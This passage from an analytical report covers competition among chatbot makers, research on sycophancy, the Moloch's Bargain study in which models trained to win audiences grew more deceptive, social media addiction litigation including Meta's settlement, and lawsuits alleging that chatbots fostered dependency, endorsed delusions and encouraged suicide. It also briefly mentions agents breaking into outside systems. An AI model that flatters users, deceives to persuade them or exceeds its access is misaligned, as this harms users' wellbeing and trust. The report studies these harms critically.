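In the paper's counterexample, Ana and Ben can each pick one of ten options, only one of which is right, or decline to choose. The right option is worth 0.9 to them, a wrong one is worth nothing, and declining is worth 0.1. Both companies know the answer. One gets 0.25 if Ana picks correctly and 0.75 if Ben declines. The other gets 0.25 if Ben picks correctly and 0.75 if Ana declines.

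If each company must offer everyone the same chatbot, both can settle on revealing nothing. Ana and Ben then decline, and each company gets 0.75. A company that revealed the answer would inform both users and get only 0.25. So Ana and Ben end up with 0.1 each, although either company could have given them both 0.9.

With personalized chatbots, one company can gain by telling only Ana, and the other by telling only Ben. Both users then get 0.9, and the companies are left with 0.25 each. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Thisse and Vives, in which companies that can charge each customer a different price compete so hard that prices fall to cost.

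In general, they prove that every user does nearly as well as with an aligned chatbot if the companies can personalize and two conditions hold. Each company's payoff must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and a weighted mix of the companies' parts for each user must come close to that user's interests. The aligned chatbot in this comparison knows only what all the relevant companies know. Under these conditions, a new user with unusual preferences doesn't spoil the result for the others, as one can without personalization.

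The researchers tested the second condition on survey answers, using demographic groups as the users. Adding models improved the match, but some groups were consistently harder to match than others. Among ideological groups, the very conservative group was the hardest to match.

Personalization looks less helpful in practice, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in their tests that user profiles made chatbots more sycophantic. This is consistent with the theorem, because if every company gains from flattering Ana, personalization helps them all flatter her more effectively.

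### How a better model can make users worse off

Many people use AI through a platform that chose the model for them, such as a design app that licenses its image generator. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study markets where each platform picks one model and users pick a platform. A platform's payoff is the number of users it attracts multiplied by how well its model serves them.

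Their main example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. The models' quality scores are:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When only models 1 and 2 exist, each platform takes a different one. Group A uses model 1, group B uses model 2, and average welfare is 0.85. Then model 3 arrives with the best overall average. The platform serving group A switches to it and raises its payoff from 0.45 to 0.455. The other platform gets 0.40 if it stays with model 2, but 0.42 if it also switches and takes half of all users. Once both have switched, neither platform offers the model that suited group B best, and average welfare falls to 0.84.

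The loss is small, but welfare would have risen to 0.855 if the platforms had offered models 2 and 3. The example also depends on platforms earning more from users they serve better. If every user were worth the same, each platform would get half the market either way and would have no reason to leave group B's favorite model.

Wei and colleagues give a second example, in which a third platform lowers welfare from about 0.215 to 0.210, but the example appears to contain an error. They measure welfare by the best model available to each group. When the platforms offer models 1, 3 and 6, they report welfare of 0.1996, although models 3 and 6 alone gave 0.2148. Adding model 1 can't make any group's best available model worse. Their simulation with image-generating models is better evidence of how adding platforms affects welfare. In it, adding platforms raised welfare, though never to the best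 possible level. Adding a model that closely resembled an existing leader made the platforms more alike.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training a model to win customers affects its honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions for each item. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who explained what they thought of the versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write like the winner and to predict the audience's comments.

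GPT-4o checked the results for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the main type of deception in each task.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
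| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior also increased in both models. The largest change was on social media, where Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look steeper than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches.

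The experiment also doesn't establish that deception won the audience. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly more successful. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirms that the pitches were more persuasive to people, but not that the false claims were the reason.

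The simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* saw only the messages. They never received a product that didn't match its description, so they couldn't return it, write a bad review or avoid the seller next time. In Klein and Leffler's theory, those reactions keep sellers honest. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore evidence about competition to persuade people who can't check what they're told. That describes much political advertising and many social media posts better than online shopping.

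### Whether chatbot users are like the users in the models

Users of today's chatbots can switch easily, and the companies' political leanings may differ enough to offset one another. But their chatbots' flattery differs mainly in degree. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested approved of users' actions more often than humans did. An overly critical chatbot could balance the others, but a company might struggle to sell one, since the objective version in Naveed and Fain's experiment got the lowest satisfaction ratings.

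Users would also need to know how each chatbot is biased. Many of the forum users Noshin and colleagues studied believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable in order to keep people engaged and attract subscribers. But someone who suspects a motive still doesn't know how far to discount a particular answer. People judging advice about a marriage or a career can't run the long evaluation that the theorem assumes, and some of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the flattering chatbot objective.

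According to the theorem, users get more of whatever their payoff measures. If that is good advice, competition can help in the ways Collina and colleagues describe. But just over half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the flattering assistant, apparently because it made them feel understood. Companies that compete for these users have a reason to supply that feeling, whether or not the advice is good.

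People seem to want only so much flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who didn't know which chatbot they were using slightly disliked one that was more sycophantic than the standard version. They also chose GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o 5.6 percentage points more often, and the study found no sign that greater sycophancy explained this preference. These results suggest that companies may already offer the level of flattery users prefer. If so, competition discourages them from adding more but gives them no reason to offer less, even if less would be better for users.

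## Social media addiction lawsuits, 2022 to 2026

Competition gives a company little reason to offer less of what its customers keep choosing, but a court can create one by making the company pay for the harm. Since 2022, thousands of American families, hundreds of school districts and most state governments have sued Meta (Facebook and Instagram), Google (YouTube), TikTok and Snap (Snapchat). They argue that the companies designed their apps to be hard to stop using and hid the risks from children and parents.

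### Suing over design, not content

A family that sues a social media company because a child saw harmful posts will usually lose in an American court. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The First Amendment's protection of speech also limits what a court can order a publisher to do.

Plaintiffs therefore sue over the product. Suppose a 14-year-old stops eating after watching hundreds of dieting videos. A suit over the videos would probably fail, because other people made them. But the family can also complain that the app sent notifications at 2 a.m. and had no working time limit, as a driver might complain about weak brakes. This alleges a *design defect*, a fault in how a product was designed rather than in how one unit was made. Plaintiffs often also claim *failure to warn*, arguing that the company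 knew of a danger its users would not expect and didn't tell them.

Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, sees the focus on product design as a way around Section 230. It warns that once authorities convince judges and juries that they are really targeting design, "all bets are off." The objection has some force, because an endless feed would not keep people awake without videos they wanted to watch. But the same videos would probably keep fewer people awake in an app that stopped at midnight, so design contributes too.

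Judges have had to separate the two claim by claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California. In November 2023 she let negligence and defective design claims proceed where they did not depend on the companies' publishing other people's content, according to pq-cybarg's *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, an unsigned online chronology. In October 2024 she also let most of the states' claims proceed, though Section 230 limited some. PPC Land (2026) reports that Massachusetts's highest court reached a similar view in April 2026, ruling that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta.

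The First Amendment question is less settled. Lawfare quotes a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that protects a platform's choices about its feed because they "give the feed a particular expressive quality." But in August 2026, a federal judge considering a California law held that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. The two rulings might be compatible, because a platform that removes posts it finds hateful expresses an opinion more clearly than one that shows whatever a teenager will probably keep watching. A higher court will probably have to decide.

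### Three groups of cases

Courts have grouped most of the suits so that one judge can handle many similar cases. In each group, the judge picks a few for *bellwether trials*, which are held first to show how the other cases are likely to end.

| Court | Plaintiffs | Main results by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California state court, Los Angeles | Individuals, in more than 3,000 cases | One verdict for $6 million; settlements in later test cases |
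| Federal court, Oakland | Individuals, school districts and states, in more than 3,000 cases | Settlement of the first school district test case; settlement between Meta and the states |
| Other states' own courts | State attorneys general | New Mexico's $375 million verdict against Meta |

A state suing under its consumer protection law has an easier task than an individual, who has to prove that an app harmed them. The state can win by showing that a company deceived people, without proving that the app made any particular child ill. The states also accused Meta of violating a federal privacy law by collecting data from children under 13.

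A group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, soon after the Facebook documents became public. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says they found that Meta had designed features to addict children, recorded the harm in its internal documents, and not warned parents. The states sued Meta in October 2023. Meta has always denied the allegations.

### The verdicts of March 2026

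New Mexico's case reached a verdict first. The state argued that the design of Meta's products exposed minors to psychological harm and sexual exploitation. On March 24, 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million toward repairing the harm and capped minors' accounts at 90 hours a month.

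The Los Angeles verdict came one day later, in a suit against Meta and YouTube by a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. The jury had to decide whether the companies had been negligent, meaning that they had failed to take reasonable care. California law also requires that the negligence be a substantial factor in causing the harm, though not necessarily the only cause. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

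The $6 million verdict is less than Meta earns in an hour, based on its profit of $15.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But K.G.M.'s lawsuit was a test case, and if all 3,000 cases in the California group ended the same way, the companies would owe $18 billion. That estimate is crude, because some plaintiffs would lose and others might win more than K.G.M. did.

The states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, according to EPIC, a privacy group. They obtained these through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. At the states' federal trial in August, jurors heard from Arturo Béjar, a former leader of Meta's child safety work. They also heard testimony about limiting the access of Instagram's chief to data on teen safety (Bell, 2026, *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*). Such evidence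 can show what the company knew, which matters for a charge of deception or failure to warn, though it can't prove that Instagram harmed a particular child. It also matters for the argument about markets, since a company can't repair a fault for commercial reasons if the people in charge don't see evidence of it.

### Settlements before trial

After March, the companies settled one test case after another:

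- In May, all four companies settled the first federal school district case. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, says they had chosen that case themselves.
- In July, TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff in the next Los Angeles case, who then dropped the claim against Meta.
- By early November, all four had settled with Kadence, 18, and Shawna, 16, whose cases were due to go before a single jury. Snap was last, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th-Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that its settlements came during jury selection.

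Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that the terms of the settlements with Kadence and Shawna are confidential. Law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that such settlements defeat the purpose of test cases, which is to find out how often plaintiffs win and how much a case is worth. Gregory Dickinson, also a law professor, thought the companies were settling even cases they might win to avoid the risk of a massive verdict.

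Settling may be sensible for both sides, but others learn less from it. An engineer deciding whether to add autoplay to a new app can't account for the cost of a lawsuit if the cost of the last one isn't public. The next federal school district trial, for Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027.

### What Meta agreed to

The federal trial of the states' claims began on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the judge approved the agreement the same day. The state attorneys general and Meta had been negotiating for more than two years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Texas made its own deal, while Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement.

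The agreement covers users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states and territories. Its main terms are:

| Feature | Default for teenagers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours a day | A parent can raise the limit |
| Access at night | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent can lift the block |
| Notifications in school hours | Muted | A parent can adjust this |
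| Counts of likes | Hidden | A parent can show them |
| Order of the feed | Personalized ranking | The teenager or a parent can choose a chronological feed |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager or a parent can turn it off |
| Infinite scroll | On | The agreement provides no setting |

Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must offer teenagers a chronological feed that contains only posts from friends and accounts they follow. Meta has to make this offer within 10 days of identifying a new teen account and repeat it every 90 days unless the teenager turns off the reminders. The offer must not favor either answer.

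In the table, the changes that limit how long teenagers use the apps generally apply automatically, while changes to what the feed does are optional or absent. The settlement therefore reduces teenagers' time on the apps but leaves the feed's objective the same. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the settlement does not cover infinite scroll. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy group, objects that most teenagers will keep a feed built to maximize their attention, because optional safety tools often reach only a small fraction of young users.

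Messages don't count toward the daily limit, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes, unless they were padded to reach that length. Someone who has used up two hours on short clips can therefore keep watching long videos until midnight. That gives Meta a reason to promote longer videos, which could be better or worse for teenagers than clips.

To apply these rules to teenagers, Meta must estimate or check the age of every user in the participating states within a year. If it uses a commercial method, that method may mistake no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. If Meta hasn't assessed new users' ages 14 days after they join, it will treat them as teenagers, even if they say they are adults.

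An independent auditor, whom Meta pays and the states help choose, can examine Meta's data, staff and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, and the auditor must approve the plan.

Few of these changes were due by early December 2026. Meta has until late December to add the interruptions and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to introduce the time limit and the night block. No one will be able to measure for some time whether teenagers sleep more or just move to other apps.

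### The part that depends on rivals

Meta worries about teenagers moving to other apps. "When teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another," it wrote in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), which called on TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules. The agreement therefore has a second phase, which starts only if rivals accept similar limits:

| | First phase | Second phase |
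|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration | Five years | Until the agreement ends in 2036 |

The second phase would cut the time of a teenager who uses only Instagram from two hours to one, but only the longer night block would affect a teenager who already splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook.

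Meta also keeps part of the money back until its rivals join. Public accounts disagree about how much, and about the total. PPC Land added up the payment schedule attached to the court document, which gives these figures:

- Meta must pay $11.66 billion over ten years whatever its rivals do.
- It must pay another $5.02 billion if the conditions about rivals are met in every participating state and territory.
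- It must also pay $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million to settle separate privacy claims.

The minimum is therefore $12.19 billion and the maximum $17.21 billion. Meta's own figure of about $18 billion apparently includes Texas, according to PBS. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the Texas deal at just over $1 billion, which accounts for most of the difference.

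Meta's announcement names two rivals, TikTok and YouTube, but the court document also names Snap. All three must adopt equivalent limits before the second phase can begin, whether by agreement with a state, because a law requires it, or voluntarily with an auditor's certificate. Before the states can collect the extra money, any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe them at least as much as Meta's conditional payment. Snap's profits are far below that threshold, which may be why Meta left it out.

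A simple example shows why Meta would want such a clause. Suppose Meta's yearly earnings from one teenager depend on who has time limits:

| | Rival has no limits | Rival has limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta has no limits | $100 | $120 |
| Meta has limits | $70 | $85 |

Meta and its rival each earn more without limits, whatever the other does, so neither will adopt them first, even if both would accept a rule that applied to everyone. Once a court has imposed limits on Meta (the bottom row), Meta gains $15 per teenager if its rival adopts them too, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount. The $5 billion works as such a payment, rewarding the states for binding Meta's competitors. Joseph McNally, a lawyer quoted by the Daily Journal, called the clause "strategic" because it keeps Meta from being at a disadvantage after it adopts the changes.

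This does address the problem of competition, and no customer could have arranged it. It also benefits Meta, which keeps the $5 billion if its rivals never join. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, observe that if the rivals do join, they face the same restrictions, while Meta's recommendation business stays largely intact. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the payment a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it.

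A new app joins the list of rivals once it reaches 5 million American teenagers a month who spend an average of at least half an hour a day on it. But the agreement excludes apps that are mainly AI chatbots, so teenagers could spend the hours they save talking to a chatbot without affecting the deal.

The first sign of how rivals will respond is not very encouraging. In September, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller finds TikTok's promises to change its product "pretty weak compared to Meta's." If so, they may not count as equivalent to Meta's. Alabama is also a party to Meta's agreement, which entitles Meta to easier terms in any state that treats a rival more leniently. This clause was meant to tighten the rules everywhere, but it could loosen them in Alabama.

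### Whether the payments change the calculation

A lawsuit adds to the cost of keeping a profitable fault, such as the cooking app's watermelon videos. Comparing the payments with Meta's earnings from teenagers would show whether it adds enough, but Meta doesn't report those earnings.

Meta's total advertising revenue is public, and at the rate of the second quarter of 2026 it comes to about $237 billion a year. The guaranteed payments average $1.17 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of that revenue, and the conditional payments would raise the share to 0.7 percent. Rossini (2026) arrives at a similar proportion in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*.

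If teenagers in the participating states brought in 2 percent of Meta's advertising revenue, or about $4.7 billion a year, the guaranteed payments would take about a quarter of it, and all the payments together about 35 percent. These teenagers would still be very profitable. The payments would cancel out the revenue from them only if it were 0.5 to 0.7 percent of Meta's total. If the time limits cut revenue from these teenagers by a quarter, Meta would lose another $1.2 billion a year, about as much as the guaranteed payments.

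Meta owes California a fixed $153.6 million each year, whether the state's teenagers scroll for 20 minutes a day or two hours. The payment punishes past conduct but gives engineers no reason to make the feed less compulsive. The two-hour limit does a little better, because engineers gain nothing by holding a teenager's attention past two hours unless a parent has raised the limit. Below the limit, Meta still gains if a teenager who spends 50 minutes a day on Instagram starts spending 90.

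Future lawsuits are more likely to change Meta's behavior, because their cost depends on what the company does from now on. The agreement does not settle the claims of individuals and school districts, and states can still sue over new conduct. Courts can award far more than companies offer in settlements. Keller mentions a $25 billion judgment that New Mexico won against Meta in a separate data privacy case. That exceeds what 51 jurisdictions will get from the teen safety deal.

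So far, the cost of liability seems to have made Meta restrict teenagers' hours but not stop ranking their feeds for engagement. That is still more than users had achieved by leaving.

### Objections to the lawsuits and the settlement

The companies' best defense is that causation is hard to prove. Dickinson notes how hard it is for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her. Someone who used Instagram heavily at 14 may have done so because she was already lonely and anxious. The experiments in which people cut back on social media found little or no average effect on adults' well-being, but a product with little effect on most adults could still seriously harm a few children. The jury found K.G.M.'s evidence convincing, but its verdict isn't a scientific finding about teenagers.

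Critics concerned with free speech object more to the settlement than to the verdicts. A federal appeals court had temporarily blocked a California law on displaying like counts to minors, and Lawfare argues that states should not use a settlement to get what the Constitution kept them from getting by law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, fears that attorneys general will use their new power over "age inappropriate content" to press Meta to hide posts about sexuality or reproductive health. It also objects that adults will have to undergo an age check and that the settlement does not limit how many of them Meta may mistake for teenagers. Because Meta agreed to these terms, nobody in court had a reason to argue for users who dislike them. AEI, a think tank, lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal.

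The agreement also relies heavily on parents. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that companies should make their products safe instead of relying on parents to police their children. Many parents will never open the settings, and others will raise the limit after a week of arguments. Supervision may leave a teenager with a hostile parent worse off, because it gives the parent the usernames of the teenager's contacts and of everyone who messages them.

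The auditor's full reports will probably stay confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, warned that the public is unlikely to see the actual data. The auditor must publish a summary of each report, but the first is more than a year away. Published figures could have helped parents choose between apps, because they can't judge for themselves how an app affects a child's sleep, but a confidential audit helps only the states.

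Some officials think the deal is too lenient on Meta. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts," according to Orlando Weekly. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general says the deal omits child protections the state won at trial. That claim is doubtful for time limits, because New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, while Meta accepted a limit of two hours a day elsewhere, though parents can raise it.

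### The European approach

European regulators have challenged the feed's design more directly. In July 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook break the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations. The American agreement mutes many notifications and makes autoplay and personalized ranking optional for teenagers, but leaves infinite scroll unchanged.

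The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue without having to persuade a jury that the app harmed a particular person. For Meta, 6 percent of advertising revenue alone would be about $14 billion, more than the American states are sure to receive over ten years. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can contest them.

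## Lawsuits and laws on chatbot harm, 2024 to 2026

Social media companies ranked feeds for more than a decade before they faced a large wave of lawsuits over design, while chatbot companies were sued less than two years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, filed what her lawyers call the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her lawyers included the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 to sue over social media. By December 2026, families, survivors and at least ten states had sued OpenAI. Courts have mostly decided whether such suits can go ahead, not whether the allegations are true.

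### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. She alleges that her 14-year-old son began using it in April 2023, became dependent on it, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024. If her complaint is right, even his therapist did not know about the app and wrongly blamed social media for his problems.

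Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In May 2025, the court let most of the claims proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would offer a remedy.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what a chatbot writes. The court let them raise that right but was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output is speech. It reasoned that speech has to express something, and doubted that anyone makes an expressive choice when a language model generates the words. Law professor Eric Goldman, in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replied that words strung together are obviously speech and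 that a court could only question whose speech they are. Goldman is probably right that this is the better question, but no court answered it in Garcia's case.

The defendants also called the app a service rather than a product. *Strict liability*, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, applies only to products. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas a character expressed.

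Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of that line. A family can complain about a 2 a.m. notification without complaining about any video, but a chatbot's flattery consists of its words. Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical," because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Plaintiffs can reasonably answer that flattery is a tendency across millions of replies, which a company can measure and reduce in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. They can object to that tendency without asking a court to forbid any particular sentence.

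Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. Because no appeals court reviewed the ruling, later plaintiffs can cite only one trial judge's preliminary view.

### The first suits against OpenAI

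On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over their son's death. They allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage and that OpenAI's design for engagement conflicted with its safety rules, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18.

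The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits in California on November 6, 2025. Four concern the deaths of people aged 17 to 48, and three concern adults who say ChatGPT caused delusions or other psychological harm. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward real-world support.

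The lawyers then asked for a single judge to handle all eight cases. Their petition, filed with the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists features that they say OpenAI designed to foster dependency:

- a memory that stores intimate details
- human mannerisms that suggest empathy
- "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions"
- a habit of prolonging conversations
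- availability at any hour

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cautions that the petition is one side's account. According to the petition, all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025, the month of the withdrawn update. But any harm that built up over the following summer would involve the milder version that replaced that update.

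On February 3, 2026, a judge joined twelve cases as Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because they had sued first and the order paused every case until the courts assigned a new judge.

Some plaintiffs never used the product they blame. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Another suit is on behalf of a victim of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If the allegations are true, these harms are serious externalities. The victims could not have protected themselves by canceling a subscription, but they or their families can sue.

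### The states join in

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight filed separately but shared lawyers, and that their complaints contained long identical passages.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The harms they list include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite its admissions about agents that broke into outside systems. Sycophancy is a small part of the complaint. The states present it, along with the models' imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI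 manipulates users to increase engagement.

Private plaintiffs filed five suits in the same week. One is a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law brought the other four in San Francisco, including one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

In November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, so the claim does not depend on harm to OpenAI's customers.

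The San Francisco proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Schulman had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, and Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product.

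OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service," according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, the strict liability claims will probably fail, but the plaintiffs also allege negligence, which can apply to services. National Law Review expects AI companies to try Section 230 as a defense. That defense looks weaker for chatbots than it was for social media, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, not from other users.

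### Three ways to sue over flattery

Suppose the cooking app's assistant praises a user for eating rice left on the counter for two days, and the user becomes ill. A lawyer could make three claims about that reply.

**Design defect.** The lawyer could argue that the company should have built a less flattering assistant. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. It is also defective if it was a substantial factor in the harm, unless the company proves that its benefits outweigh its risks.

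The second test depends heavily on whether a safer design was feasible. National Law Review suggests this may be hard to show, because nobody programs a language model's individual sentences and even developers can't say exactly why a model produced them. But OpenAI didn't need to explain each sentence to make GPT-5 less flattering than GPT-4o. California courts generally don't allow repairs a company made after an injury as proof of negligence, but they let juries consider them in strict liability cases. Whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore decide how plaintiffs can use GPT-5 as evidence.

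OpenAI could answer that reducing flattery has drawbacks, since GPT-6 Astra withheld deserved support more often in the *FIGS* benchmark when told to put accuracy first. A jury would have to weigh the people who lose that support against those harmed by flattery.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company knew of the danger and that a warning would have made a difference. The second may be difficult to show, because the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not clearly reduce a flattering chatbot's influence.

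A warning to parents might work better, because a parent who reads it isn't in the middle of a flattering conversation. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the dangers, and the court accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. Goldman asks whether Garcia would have seen a warning, since she wasn't the user.

If the company advertised the assistant as trustworthy, a state could sue it for deceptive practice. This is probably the easiest claim to win, for the same reason as in the states' cases against Meta, but it is also the least closely tied to the flattery. A company could stop calling its chatbot safe and leave the chatbot unchanged, unless a court also ordered changes to the product, as New Mexico's court did with Meta.

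### Where causation is hardest

Individual plaintiffs must show that the chatbot's fault was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in their harm. According to Mondaq, causation and proof are central to these cases, and statistics alone may not be enough.

Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's users would have a mental health crisis in a given month anyway, and that its flattery causes 30 more. The company is responsible for those 30 crises, but if nothing distinguishes the 130 people, each has only a 23 percent chance of being one of the 30, so none can show that flattery was the more likely cause. On such evidence, plaintiffs would win only if flattery more than doubled the number of crises.

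Chat records can show how one person's case differs from another's. They contain the chatbot's own words, with dates, next to what the user wrote, whereas a feed leaves a list of videos that someone watched. Lawyers can point to a reply that endorsed a delusion and to what the user did next. The records can also help the company. OpenAI, for example, counted the chatbot's messages urging Adam Raine to seek help.

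Earlier mental illness complicates many cases. OpenAI relies on it in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, while Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems. Neither fact settles whether a chatbot caused the harm, because a chatbot can make an existing illness worse, and a person without a diagnosis can become ill for reasons nobody discovers.

Plaintiffs who blame sycophancy specifically must also prove that a less flattering chatbot would have led to a different outcome. The experiments on flattery offer limited help because they tested ordinary adults, and researchers can't ethically run the same tests on people in crisis. Some cases also aren't mainly about flattery. The Habib family alleges that ChatGPT introduced bleak philosophical ideas without prompting, which is a different fault from agreeing with ideas a user already holds.

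Critics of the lawsuits worry about the opposite error, that courts will make companies pay for too much. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John O. McGinnis, who argues that strict liability compensates for visible harms and could discourage AI systems whose larger benefits go unseen. Some users say ChatGPT's constant support helped them through trauma or isolation, and they have no reason to appear in court. The objection is weaker against California's risk-benefit test, which lets a company present those benefits to the jury.

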